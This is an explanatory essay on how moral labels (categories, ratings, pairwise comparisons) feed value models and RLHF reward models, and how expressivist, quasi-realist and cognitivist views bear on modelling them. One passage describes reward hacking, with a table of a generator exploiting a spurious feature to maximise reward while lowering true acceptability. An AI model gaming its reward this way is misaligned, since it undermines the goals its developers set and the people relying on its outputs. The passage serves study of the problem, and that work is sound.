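# Moral labels as preference data or belief reports: expressivism, quasi-realism and the training of value models

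## What moral labels are and the two ways to read them

A moral label is a person's recorded moral judgment of an action or a text, for instance that lying to a landlord is wrong or that one chatbot reply is more acceptable than another. Researchers and AI companies collect many such labels and use them to train value models. A value model is any trained model that scores or classifies actions or texts by how good or acceptable they are.

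Anyone who trains a value model has to take a view, knowingly or not, of what a moral label records. It may record what a person favours, or it may record what a person believes, in which case it can be mistaken. Since the 1920s, philosophers have disputed whether someone who calls an act wrong is describing the act or expressing an attitude towards it. That question is related to the one about labels, but answering one does not automatically answer the other.

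### Three forms of label

The simplest moral label is a category. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) takes its labels from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members reply with one of five verdicts: the writer is in the wrong, the other party is, everybody is, nobody is, or there is too little information to tell. The dataset contains 32,766 stories and 626,714 verdicts, with a median of eight verdicts per story.

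Ratings let annotators give a degree. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed people an image and a description of an action and asked, "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?" The answers run from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable). Usually three people rated each action, and the mean of their ratings became the target for a model to match.

A pairwise comparison records only which of two options the annotator chose, so one action always ranks below the other, even when few people would call either wrong. For a second part of their collection, Lourie and colleagues paired actions from the forum and asked five crowd workers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five said it was less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

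Developers can convert between ratings and comparisons, but they lose information. Park and colleagues derive comparisons from their ratings by taking two actions shown with the same image and ranking the one with the higher mean rating first. Converting comparisons into ratings is harder, because a comparison doesn't record how much worse one option is, and people who agree on the order may disagree widely about that. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), annotators compared pairs of options and also rated how much worse the worse one was. On a coefficient where 1 means full agreement, they reached 0.977 on which option was better but only 0.335 on how much worse the other was. The pairs in that study had an intended better option, which probably made the first figure higher than it would be for ordinary material, but the gap is still large.

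The same study included pairs in which one option was better on grounds of prudence, etiquette, taste or sound evidence rather than morality. Because "better" covers all of these, an annotator who picks the better of two replies may be making a moral judgment or some other kind.

### What a classifier and a reward model do with labels

A moral classifier takes a description of an action and outputs a verdict, or a probability for each possible verdict. The developer trains it on labelled examples until its outputs come close to the labels, and it can then classify actions that nobody has labelled. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, an early and much-discussed example that can also pick the more acceptable of two actions.

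Lourie and colleagues point out that an output of 0.5 for "wrong" could mean a 50% chance that everyone would say "wrong", or it could mean that half of people certainly would. Most neural networks give a single number that combines the model's uncertainty with disagreement among people. Lourie and colleagues changed the last layer of their network so that it predicts a range of possible shares of people who would say "wrong". The range is narrow when the model is confident that people are divided.

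A reward model is a value model that developers train on comparisons, made by people or by another AI, and whose score they then use to train a further model. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

1. Annotators rank possible outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
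2. Where several people ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for example by majority.
3. From the combined rankings the developer builds a reward model, which can give a score to any output at all.
4. The developer tunes the language model so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs with high scores.

Some newer methods skip the last two steps and tune the language model on the comparisons directly. They still rest on the same labels.

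In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert remarks that even at best a reward model combines many considerations into a single score. He also compares two questions. People asked which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better can only say which they prefer, whereas their answer to who the president of the United States is can be correct or incorrect. It is far from obvious which of these a moral question resembles.

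### One item, two readings

Suppose a developer asks 100 annotators to judge the action "reading a partner's messages without asking". Sixty call it wrong and 40 do not. The developer then shows them two chatbot replies to a user who asked whether this is all right. One reply calls it wrong and the other does not. Sixty of the 100 choose the reply that calls it wrong.

These numbers are invented, but real opinion on the matter is also divided. *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age* (Vogels and Anderson, 2020) reports a survey of 4,860 US adults on looking through a partner's phone without the partner's knowledge. Of those adults, 42% said this is never acceptable, 28% rarely, 21% sometimes and 8% always. A developer who wants a yes-or-no label has to choose a cutoff, and the same answers can produce either label depending on that choice. If "rarely" and "never" both count as "wrong",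 the majority label is "wrong", by 70 to 29. If only "never" counts, it is "not wrong", by 57 to 42.

On the preference reading, the 60 votes show how much people favour one answer, and the split is itself the result. Nobody among the 100 is mistaken just for being in the minority. Asking 1,000 people instead would measure the share more precisely, and if they split 600 to 400, the developer would learn that about 60% of people really do favour that answer.

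On the report reading, the question has a right answer, and all 100 votes are fallible reports of what it is. Either 40 or 60 people are mistaken. The share of votes matters only as evidence, so the total number of votes matters more than it does on the preference reading. If annotators judge independently and are right more often than not, a split of 600 to 400 leaves much less doubt about the answer than 60 to 40, although the proportion is the same.

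On the preference reading, a moral label could reveal which verdict a person favours, which can differ from how that person behaves. Pew Research Center (2020) told respondents to answer the survey question regardless of whether they would look through the phone themselves. Some evidently answered this way, since about one in five partnered adults who call the practice unacceptable have done it, according to Vogels and Anderson.

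"Right answer" is ambiguous as well. Coyne separates evidence about some matter of fact from evidence about what a community believes or prefers. A survey can settle the factual question of whether most people in a given country would call the message-reading wrong, but the dispute in moral philosophy concerns only whether it *is* wrong. The terms used in published data sets do not always distinguish these two questions. Park and colleagues list the mean human rating as "ground truth" for their benchmark, yet they state in a footnote that by alignment they mean agreement with their US and UK annotators and not universal moral correctness. The footnote is the more careful description, because the benchmark tests only whether a model predicts those annotators' mean rating.

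### Cognitivism, expressivism and quasi-realism

Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs about how things are, and so can be true or false. On this view, an annotator who labels the message-reading "wrong" has made a claim about it. A cognitivist may still hold that all moral statements are false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* notes.

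Expressivists hold that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as disapproval of the message-reading or acceptance of a norm that forbids it. On their view, the judgment does not fundamentally describe a fact, not even the fact that the speaker disapproves. To illustrate the difference, the same encyclopedia entry contrasts saying that you dislike something with booing it.

Quasi-realism is Simon Blackburn's programme for justifying talk of moral truth, knowledge and error on an expressivist basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes it as an attempt to earn the right to speak as realists do without accepting their metaphysics. If the programme works, an expressivist who disapproves of the message-reading can justifiably say that "the message-reading is wrong" is true and that the 40 are mistaken.

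Quasi-realism offers expressivists a way to speak of mistaken labels, as cognitivists do. This is a reason to be cautious about matching expressivism with the preference reading and cognitivism with the report reading.

### The decisions, and what depends on them

Someone who collects and uses moral labels meets the choice between the readings at several points, roughly in this order:

1. What are the annotators reporting? The 60 may be voicing disapproval, stating what they believe, or guessing what most people think.
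2. Whom to ask, and in what words? Coyne argues that a measure of community opinion calls for a representative group, while evidence about an independent fact calls for people with relevant knowledge.
3. Which statistical model to fit? A preference model treats the labels as choices driven by how much each option is favoured. A latent-truth model treats them as error-prone reports of a hidden correct answer.
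4. What to do with a split? The developer can pass on "wrong", the majority verdict, or can pass on "60%".
5. What to count as a mistake, whether by an annotator or by the finished model?

A poor choice does more harm in RLHF than it would if the score only went into a table, because a second system is trained to raise that score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes the true objective, which developers want but cannot observe, from the proxy they build from labels and optimise. The two tend to rise together early in training but can diverge under stronger optimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that optimising hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a better one.

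*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a small example in which a generator can give three outputs, A, B and C. The reward is a weighted sum of true acceptability (weight 0.6) and a spurious feature unrelated to acceptability (weight 0.4).

| Output | Frequency before optimisation | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
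| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward correctly ranks A above B, but it ranks C highest. C rarely appears before optimisation, so the reward looks sound at that stage. A generator that maximises reward produces C every time, which lowers average acceptability from about 0.74 to 0.4.

The example takes the column of true acceptability as given, but with moral labels nobody can fill in that column without first choosing a reading. Suppose the developer treats the 60/40 split as a set of belief reports, settles on "wrong", and drops the other 40% of labels from the training data as errors. If the annotators were in fact expressing preferences, the developer has discarded two-fifths of the opinion that the model was supposed to capture. If the developer instead treats the labels as preferences, but the question has a right answer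 and the majority got it wrong, training will push the chatbot towards the mistaken answer. An auditor who looks only for departures from popular opinion will miss the error.

Optimisation makes the problem worse in both cases. A reward model fitted to the comparison gives a somewhat higher score to the reply that calls the message-reading wrong. A chatbot trained hard on that score will give this reply nearly always, rather than six times in ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends, among other checks, testing the finished system against human judgments held back from training. For a moral question those judgments are more moral labels, so someone has to decide how to interpret them too. A chatbot that always answers "wrong" would pass a test of agreement with the majority but fail a test of whether its answers reflect the 60/40 split.

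## What expressivists and quasi-realists say a moral judgment is

In the example of the 100 annotators, 60 called it wrong to read a partner's messages without asking. Expressivists hold that each of the 60 thereby expressed an attitude, but they have disagreed since the 1920s about which one. The answer matters to anyone who wants to treat the labels as preferences, because some of the proposed attitudes look much less like preferences than others.

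### From feelings to plans

A. J. Ayer gave the best-known early answer in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than someone who says "You stole that money". Adding "wrongly" is like saying the sentence in a tone of horror. Ayer rewrites "Stealing money is wrong" as "Stealing money!!", where the exclamation marks show a special sort of moral disapproval. On this view, an annotator who picks "wrong" is expressing a feeling. Ayer added that people also use moral words to arouse feeling in others and so get them to act. He thought "It is your duty to tell the truth" was close to a command, while "It is good to tell the truth" was little more than a suggestion.

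Ayer allowed one factual use of "wrong". A speaker may mean only that some conduct offends the moral sense of a particular society, which is an ordinary sociological claim. An annotator who labels an act "wrong" by guessing what most people would say is using the word this way, so Ayer's theory of moral judgment does not apply to that label.

Charles Stevenson, writing in the 1930s and 1940s, also held that a moral judgment expresses an attitude and tends to lead the hearer to share it. He thought moral words also have some descriptive meaning, so a speaker can give information about an act while condemning it. His account fits conversation better than annotation, because a label in a data file has no obvious hearer to influence.

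R. M. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), thought that earlier writers had made moral language too much like exclamations and commands. Rudolf Carnap, for instance, had equated "Killing is evil" with "Do not kill". Hare agreed that a moral judgment prescribes, but held that it prescribes universally. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person who calls an action wrong is committed to judging every relevantly similar action wrong, whoever does it and wherever. The annotator who condemns the message-reading is thus prescribing to everyone, themselves included.

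Simon Blackburn treats a moral judgment as part of a structured sensibility, a person's whole arrangement of attitudes. Some of these are attitudes towards other attitudes. A person may disapprove of lying, for example, and also of anyone who condemns lying but doesn't mind teaching a child to lie.

Allan Gibbard has proposed two versions. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he argues that a moral judgment expresses acceptance of norms, which are rules that forbid, permit or require actions described in non-moral terms. On his account, an action is wrong if it breaks standards that a person in a normal state of mind would be blameworthy for breaking, deliberately or through negligence. A person is blameworthy if it would be rational for them to feel guilty and for others to resent them. To call those feelings rational is to express acceptance of norms that allow them. The annotator therefore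 accepts norms that allow the person who read the messages to feel guilty and the partner to feel resentment.

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard replaced norms with plans. To judge that one ought not to read the messages is roughly to plan not to read them if one is ever in that position. Judging someone else therefore involves a plan for being that person, and some philosophers doubt that people form such plans. Ayars suggested in 2022 that the judge instead decides, on the other person's behalf, what that person is to do.

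### Expressing an attitude and reporting one

These philosophers all think that the annotator is expressing an attitude, not *reporting* one. "I disapprove of lying" is a report and is false if the speaker doesn't disapprove, whereas "Boo to lying" can be insincere but not false. Ayer illustrates the difference with boredom, which people can express by tone and gesture without saying that they are bored.

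Ayer also offers a test of whether a moral remark reports the speaker's feelings. Suppose one person says "Tolerance is a virtue" and another replies "You don't approve of it". If the first remark reported the speaker's approval, the reply would contradict it. On Ayer's theory it does not, because the first speaker made no claim about their own feelings or anything else.

The view that moral judgments report the speaker's own attitudes is a form of cognitivism, usually called subjectivism. Ayer rejected it because someone can admit that he sometimes approves of what is wrong without contradicting himself. He also rejected the view that moral judgments report a group's attitudes, because someone can say without contradiction that most people approve of something that is wrong.

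A developer who reads "wrong" as short for "I disapprove of this" has adopted subjectivism, not expressivism. The difference matters for labels because a report of disapproval might be false, since people can misjudge their own attitudes, whereas an expression of disapproval can only be insincere, careless or a slip.

### Two reasons for the view, and the cognitivist answers

Expressivists often begin with the link between moral judgment and action. In *Higher-Order Expressivism*, Bex-Priestley (2018) imagines a voter named Gertrude who says it is her duty to vote for a certain party, then votes for another. She hasn't changed her mind, taken a bribe or let her hand slip; she "just voted for someone else". Most listeners would suspect that she never really believed she had the duty. Expressivists add a principle that philosophers trace to David Hume, that belief alone never moves anyone to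 act. For example, believing that water quenches thirst doesn't move people to drink unless they want to quench their thirst. If moral judgments do move people without a separate desire, they are not simply beliefs.

Cognitivists can deny that moral judgment and motivation are so tightly linked. Some people seem to accept that an act is wrong and feel no pull against it. If such amoralists exist, moral judgment may motivate only rational people, or most people most of the time, and a belief could have that sort of link to action. Hare replied that an amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to allude to what other people condemn. This is a good description of an annotator who follows the guidelines without caring about the matter, but many cognitivists doubt that it fits every amoralist. Other cognitivists reject Hume's principle and hold that some beliefs do motivate.

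Behaviour alone won't settle what a moral judgment is. In the phone survey described earlier, some people had done things they call unacceptable. Expressivists can accept this, since they claim only that a moral judgment gives a person some motivation to act on it, which fear, selfishness or laziness may overcome.

The other main reason is that moral facts would be odd. J. L. Mackie argued that if an action were objectively required, it would have what he called "to-be-pursuedness" built into it. Kramer (2017), in *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism*, explains that such an action would call for pursuit by its own nature, whatever anyone's aims or desires, and that anyone who recognised this would feel inclined to do it. Mackie thought such a property too strange to exist. He remained a cognitivist, however, and concluded that when people call actions wrong they say something false.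 Expressivists avoid that conclusion by denying that people who call an action wrong are ascribing a property to it.

Many cognitivists answer that moral properties need not be odd, because they may be natural properties under another name. Expressivists reply with G. E. Moore's open question argument. Given any non-moral description of an act, such as "it causes distress", a competent speaker can still ask whether the act is wrong, which suggests that "wrong" means something different. But two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do, even though competent speakers could once ask whether water was H2O.

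A cognitivist can also hold that moral facts exist but depend on people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such facts to the price of a diamond, which would change if everyone came to think the stone was worth less. Judgments about prices are still beliefs, so even if Mackie was right that objective moral facts would be odd, it doesn't follow that moral judgments are attitudes rather than beliefs.

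Blackburn also supports his view with the principle that two actions cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. Anyone competent with moral words must respect this principle, and he explains why by the purpose of moral judgments, which is to guide choices among the natural features of the world. The principle also follows directly from the view of cognitivists who identify moral properties with natural ones. On either view, an annotator who gives different verdicts on two identical items has made a mistake.

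### The Frege-Geach problem

The best-known objection to expressivism concerns what happens when people use a moral clause without asserting it. Peter Geach and John Searle raised it independently in the 1960s, and Geach credited the underlying idea to Gottlob Frege. Geach's example was about tormenting a cat. The version that Blackburn discusses is about lying:

1. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
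2. Lying is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is valid, but only if "lying is wrong" means the same thing in both premises. Otherwise it would be ambiguous, like an argument that uses "bank" to mean a river bank in one premise and a savings bank in the other. Suppose the meaning of "lying is wrong" is its use to voice disapproval of lying. That fits premise 2, but a person who asserts premise 1 does not voice disapproval of lying, and someone who thinks lying is perfectly fine could accept it. So the words appear to mean different things in the two premises, and the expressivist would have to call a valid argument invalid.

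People use "wrong" without voicing disapproval in conditionals, and also when they ask whether lying is wrong, deny that it is, or wonder or hope about it. Schroeder (2012) explains the difficulty in *Frege–Geach problem*: for Ayer, "wrong" works more like "dammit" than like "common", but the usual accounts of complex sentences rely on what their parts are about or what would make them true.

Hare replied in 1970 that everyone faces a version of this problem. "Green" means the same thing in "this is green" and "this is not green", even though the sentences are true in different circumstances, because it makes the same contribution to both. Expressivists can likewise say that "wrong" always makes the same contribution to the attitude a whole sentence expresses. In *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, Schroeder (2008) grants that this shows how "wrong" could keep one meaning, but he regards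 it as only the promise of a solution. Expressivists still have to say which attitude a complex sentence expresses, for "not", "if" and every other such construction, and show why that attitude clashes with the attitudes it should clash with.

### Blackburn's reply and the cost of a full solution

Blackburn tried to give an expressivist account of conditionals in *Spreading the Word* (1984). As Schroeder sets out the proposal, premise 1 expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. A person who accepts it disapproves of disapproving of lying without also disapproving of getting one's brother to lie. Anyone who accepts both premises but not the conclusion is then in the state that they disapprove of. Blackburn says such a person has a "fractured sensibility". They can repair it by accepting the conclusion or giving up a premise, which are the options that logic allows.

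Mark van Roojen showed in 1996 that this account would count some invalid arguments as valid. We can replace premise 1 with "It is wrong to disapprove of lying without disapproving of getting your little brother to lie." On Blackburn's account, this sentence expresses the same attitude as the conditional, so the new argument should also be valid. It isn't, because a person can think a combination of attitudes is wrong and still have it without contradicting themselves, just as someone can think murder is wrong and still commit one. Validity requires the kind of inconsistency that exists between believing something and believing its opposite.

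Expressivists then turned to "not", which was harder to explain than it looked. Schroeder shows why with an example from Nicholas Unwin (changed here from stealing to lying). A "not" can go in three places in "Jon thinks that lying is wrong", but in only two in "Jon disapproves of lying".

| What Jon thinks | The matching attitude |
|---|---|
| Jon doesn't think that lying is wrong | Jon doesn't disapprove of lying |
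| Jon thinks that lying is not wrong | ? |
| Jon thinks that not lying is wrong | Jon disapproves of not lying |

A gap like the one in the middle row appears in moral labels. Forty of the 100 annotators did not call the message-reading wrong. Some may have judged it all right, and others may have had no view. If a form offers only "wrong" and "not wrong", both groups have to tick the same box. An expressivist needs two different states of mind to tell the two groups apart, but simple disapproval, present or absent, supplies only one.

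Most expressivists fill the gap with a second attitude, something like tolerance, and assume that it conflicts with disapproval. Schroeder objects that the same gap opens for "and", the past tense, "possibly" and combinations of these. Each needs a new attitude, so expressivists soon need thousands, whereas ordinary descriptive sentences need only one, belief. Critics think an expressivist who keeps adding attitudes has merely said that each sentence expresses whatever state would give it the right logic.

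Another repair, developed in Schroeder's *Being For* (2008), is to give the attitude more internal structure. Suppose that to think lying wrong is to be in favour of blaming people for lying. This creates a third place for "not". To think that lying is *not* wrong is to be in favour of *not* blaming people for it. The two judgments involve the same attitude, directed at blaming in one case and at not blaming in the other, and their clash resembles the clash between contradictory beliefs.

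Expressivists must also explain mixed sentences such as "lying is wrong or grass is green". "Or" should mean the same there as in "snow is white or grass is green", so an expressivist's account of "or" in moral sentences also constrains the account of sentences about snow and grass. To explain a few moral words, expressivists therefore need a theory of meaning for the whole language. Schroeder argues that even the most promising theory of this kind fails to account for tense, some quantifiers and words such as "possibly".

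Some philosophers try to avoid expressivism's problems with logic by adopting hybrid theories, on which a moral judgment combines an attitude with an ordinary belief. The belief can then explain most of the judgment's logical relations to other judgments. Bex-Priestley defends one such theory. Schroeder thinks hybrid theories offer grounds for optimism, though their defenders must still explain how complex sentences get their meanings.

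Expressivists also have difficulty explaining degrees of certainty. Michael Smith pointed out in 2002 that moral judgments vary in certainty, in how serious people think the matter is, and in how well they would survive new information. Desires seem to vary only in strength and stability. If strength corresponds to seriousness and stability to resistance to new information, desires have no feature left to correspond to certainty. Yet an annotator can be quite sure that a white lie is slightly wrong and unsure whether eating meat is gravely wrong. Several expressivists have proposed answers, and the debate continues. Cognitivists can explain such cases easily, because on their view certainty is how strongly a person believes the claim, and seriousness is part of what they believe.

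### Gibbard's pairs of worlds and norms

Gibbard models the logic of moral judgments on the logic of beliefs from the start. Philosophers often represent a belief by the possibilities it rules out. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and the belief that it is raining rules out every world in which it isn't. Gibbard extends this to pairs (*w*, *n*), where *w* is a possible world and *n* is a complete set of norms that forbids, permits or requires each possible action. A factual judgment rules out pairs because of their world, and a purely moral judgment rules out pairs because of their norms.

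The argument about lying needs only four kinds of norm set, if "wrong" is simplified to "forbidden by the norms":

| The norms forbid | If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong | Lying is wrong | Getting your brother to lie is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | open | open | open |
| only lying | ruled out | open | ruled out |
| only getting your brother to lie | open | ruled out | open |
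| neither | open | ruled out | ruled out |

Together the two premises rule out every row but the first, and the conclusion holds in that row. In general, if *R*(*J*) is the set of pairs that a judgment *J* rules out, then premises *P*₁ and *P*₂ entail a conclusion *C* when *R*(*C*) is contained in *R*(*P*₁) ∪ *R*(*P*₂). Anyone who accepts the premises has then already ruled out everything that the conclusion rules out. Judgments are inconsistent when together they rule out every pair.

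The device also distinguishes the two groups among the 40 annotators. Those who think the message-reading is not wrong rule out every pair whose norms forbid it, while those with no view leave open some pairs whose norms forbid it and some whose norms don't. People don't need a complete set of norms in mind, because the pairs they leave open represent what they haven't decided.

Most moral judgments depend on both facts and norms. "What Sam did was wrong" rules out every pair of a possible world and a set of norms in which the norms do not forbid what Sam does in that world. Two annotators who accept the same norms may therefore still label a story differently, for example if only one of them imagines that the couple in it had agreed to share their phones.

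Critics accept that the pairs give the right logic but question whether they explain it. The table shows which judgments conflict if accepting and rejecting a norm conflict as contradictory beliefs do. Schroeder includes Gibbard among those who assume this conflict without explaining it. Gibbard answers that everyone has to make a similar assumption somewhere, even about belief. His later version, which replaces norms with complete plans, makes the assumption easier to accept, since someone can coherently want both to go out tonight and to stay in, but makes a mistake by planning to do both.

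### Quasi-realism and minimal truth

The early expressivists gave up much of ordinary moral thinking. Carnap concluded that there could be no moral knowledge or error, and Ayer held that moral judgments have no validity. Quasi-realists think this was unnecessary. *Expressivism* (van Roojen 2015) describes most contemporary expressivists as quasi-realists, because they aim to vindicate everyday moral practice. The work on the Frege-Geach problem is part of this project, because people are entitled to reason with moral claims only if moral arguments can be valid.

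Many quasi-realists rely on minimalism about truth, the view that "it is true that lying is wrong" means no more than "lying is wrong". On this view, to call a claim true is just to affirm it, and truth is not a further relation between the claim and the world. Anyone who disapproves of lying, and so is willing to say that lying is wrong, may therefore also say that this is true.

Some philosophers in the 1990s hoped that minimalism would also solve the Frege-Geach problem. They reasoned that if moral sentences can be true, moral arguments can be valid in the ordinary way. Schroeder replies that he can state the whole problem without using the word "true". Minimalism explains what "lying is wrong" means after "it is true that", but it doesn't explain "if" or "not".

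Quasi-realism does not imply that whatever a person approves of is right. An expressivist holds that it is appropriate to say "lying is wrong" when one disapproves of lying, just as it is appropriate to say "grass is green" when one believes that grass is green. In neither case does the speaker's state of mind make the statement true. Quasi-realists treat the claim that two people with opposite moral views are both right as itself a moral claim, and a rather permissive one. Kramer similarly treats expressivism as an account of what people are doing when they engage in moral discourse, and the claim that morality is objective as a claim within morality, so a person can consistently accept both.

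Quasi-realism's success may make expressivism indistinguishable from cognitivism. If "true" is minimal, "belief" may be too, and a belief would be any state of mind that people express with a sentence that can be true. Moral judgments would then be beliefs, as cognitivists claim. Blackburn replies by distinguishing minimal beliefs from robust ones, which represent how things are. James Dreier instead distinguishes realism from expressivism by what each uses to explain moral thought and talk. A realist explains them partly by the moral properties they are about, whereas an expressivist explains talk of moral properties by how people think and speak. Bex-Priestley finds Dreier's proposal unsuccessful and defines expressivism as the view that moral beliefs are necessarily desire-like states.

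On all three proposals, an expressivist can agree with annotators who insist that their labels record what they believe.

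## Whether expressivism settles how labels should be modelled

A developer who accepts expressivism may think that it also settles how to read moral labels. The reasoning is short:

1. Moral judgments express attitudes.
2. Attitudes are preferences.
3. The right statistical model for preferences is a preference model.
4. So moral labels are preference data, and a preference model is the right one for them.

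This is a reconstruction of a tempting argument. Ayer, Hare, Blackburn and Gibbard wrote about moral language, not training data, so both the argument and the objections below apply their theories to labels.

### From expressivism to preference data

Premise 1 is about judgments, but the conclusion is about labels. An annotator can tick "wrong" without expressing any moral attitude of her own, as explained in the previous section. So even if expressivism is true, a developer still needs evidence about what these annotators were doing when they chose their labels.

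Premise 1 also doesn't imply that moral judgments are preferences, because expressivists mainly share a claim about what moral judgments are not. Besides the feelings, norms and plans already described, the attitude could be a belief that does not represent the world, which is the view of Mark Timmons and Terence Horgan that Streumer (2025) mentions in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*. Blackburn has written that it wouldn't matter if "attitude" were not quite the right word, as long as the state differs from a belief with truth conditions as realists understand them.

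In the ordinary sense, a preference ranks at least two options, but a person can disapprove of a single act without comparing it to anything. Suppose two annotators see the same pair of chatbot replies, one that mocks the user and one that insults the user's partner. The first annotator may disapprove of both and choose the less bad one. The second may think both acceptable and choose the one she finds funnier. If they choose the same reply, their labels are identical, and nobody can recover the first annotator's disapproval from them. Gibbard's norms need not rank the actions they permit. Moral attitudes also typically involve demands on other people, which many preferences do not.

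A defender of premise 2 could use "preference" more broadly, to mean whatever leads a person to choose one answer over another. Anyone who ticks "wrong" would then be expressing a preference, but so would anyone who ticks "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. In this sense all labels are preference data, including answers to factual questions, so the conclusion does not depend on expressivism.

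Premise 3 is doubtful too, because the choice of a statistical model depends on how the answers come about and what the developer wants to learn from them. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score and makes the chance of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their scores. Suppose people lift pairs of boxes and say which is heavier. They make more mistakes when the weights are close, so the Bradley-Terry model may describe their answers well, even though every question has a right answer.

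A latent-truth model can also be suitable for modelling attitudes. Suppose one annotator judges the same 200 stories on five days and sometimes ticks a box carelessly. A developer who wants to know her settled attitude to each story could treat that attitude as the hidden answer and her ticks as error-prone reports of it.

A more modest argument works. If annotators are expressing their own attitudes, a developer who wants to know how common each attitude is should use a model that preserves the share of annotators who express each one. This argument depends on the developer's purpose as well as on expressivism, and a cognitivist who wanted to know how common each moral belief is could make the same argument.

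### From cognitivism to factual supervision

A cognitivist may be tempted to make a matching argument that moral judgments are beliefs, and beliefs are correct or incorrect, so moral labels are too. On this argument, developers should use factual supervision, which means training on labels as answers to a question that has a right answer.

This argument works only if there are moral truths for the labels to match. Error theorists such as Mackie deny that there are any, although they typically regard moral thoughts as beliefs, as Simpson (2017) points out in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*. On Mackie's view, every label of "wrong" in a data file is false, even when it describes a story about torture. An error theorist who wants to train a useful chatbot has to aim at something other than moral truth, such as what people accept.

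Too many moral judgements may also turn out to be true. Reductive realists think that moral properties exist and that non-moral words can describe them. Streumer discusses a simple version, the subjectivism that Ayer rejected. On this view, if Fred disapproves of lying and Susan does not, Fred's "lying is wrong" and Susan's "lying is not wrong" both seem to be true.

Most reductive realists now avoid defining "wrong" by the speaker's attitudes, but their view can face a similar difficulty. On one version, "wrong" refers to whatever property tends to cause people to use the word. In Susan's community that might be a failure to maximise happiness, and in Fred's it might be a breach of Kant's categorical imperative. Susan and Fred could then both be right again. If so, a developer should look for a separate hidden answer to each item for each annotator or community, rather than one answer for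 everyone. Streumer thinks that reductive realists can avoid this result in a way described below.

Even if each item has a single right answer, labels are a good guide to it only if annotators are reliable. Klincewicz and Frank (2018), in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, argue that there is no agreed method for discovering moral facts. If a scientific theory predicts a molecule with certain properties, researchers can run an experiment to look for it, but it is much harder to say what would independently confirm a moral theory.

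They also describe a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read that an unusual disease is expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. The experimenters worded the same choice in two ways:

| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | Certain |
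| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | Risky |

If there is a right answer about which programme to choose, one of the two majorities is wrong. A thousand more participants who read the same wording would probably lean the same way. Adding annotators helps only with errors they make independently, so high agreement doesn't show that they are reliable.

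Klincewicz and Frank think that such biases trouble realists more than anti-realists, because without mind-independent moral facts there is little difference between a moral belief and a moral bias. Quasi-realists need not accept that conclusion. Someone who would choose the certain programme under one wording and the risky one under the other has taken opposite attitudes to the same choice. Blackburn requires people to judge identical cases alike, so he too can call the inconsistency a mistake.

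### Three senses of "belief report"

An annotator who ticks "wrong" might be giving any of three kinds of belief report: a sincere assertion that the message-reading is wrong, a report that she disapproves of it, or a report that her community does not accept it.

| What the tick means | When it is correct | How to check it | Right answers among 100 annotators from one community |
|---|---|---|---|
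| "This is wrong" | The act is wrong | Moral argument | One, according to most realists and quasi-realists |
| "I disapprove of this" | She disapproves of the act | Ask her again, or at greater length | One for each annotator |
| "People here don't accept this" | Most people in the community don't accept the act | A survey | One |

Expressivism is a theory about sincere moral assertions. The other two kinds of report are ordinary descriptions of one person's attitude or of many people's, so an expressivist can allow factual supervision on them without relying on quasi-realism. In the US survey described earlier, 42% of adults said that looking through a partner's phone is never acceptable, so an annotator who reports that most US adults hold this view is mistaken. The developer can correct her label without deciding whether the practice is wrong.

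Reports of one's own attitude need different handling. If 60 annotators report that they disapprove and 40 report that they don't, all 100 may be correct. In that case, a developer who replaces the minority's labels with the majority's would add 40 errors to the data. Factual supervision on such reports means training a model to predict each annotator's answer, or the share of the group that gives each answer.

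A sincere moral assertion is harder for an expressivist to call correct or incorrect. Streumer sets out how quasi-realists can do it. They take several claims that seem to require realism and interpret each as the expression of an attitude:

| Claim | Attitude that it may express |
|---|---|
| People can be mistaken about whether something is wrong | Approval of being willing to revise one's disapproval when new information comes in |
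| If one person thinks an act wrong and another thinks it right, at least one is mistaken | Disapproval of people who take opposite attitudes to the same thing in response to the same facts |
| An act that is wrong would still be wrong if we didn't think so | Disapproval of doing the act even in circumstances where we don't disapprove of it |

A quasi-realist who has these attitudes can make all three claims and, given minimalism, call them true. She can say that some of the 100 annotators are mistaken without having decided which, but to decide she has to make a moral judgment herself. If she concludes that the message-reading is wrong, she can call the 60 labels correct and use them for factual supervision.

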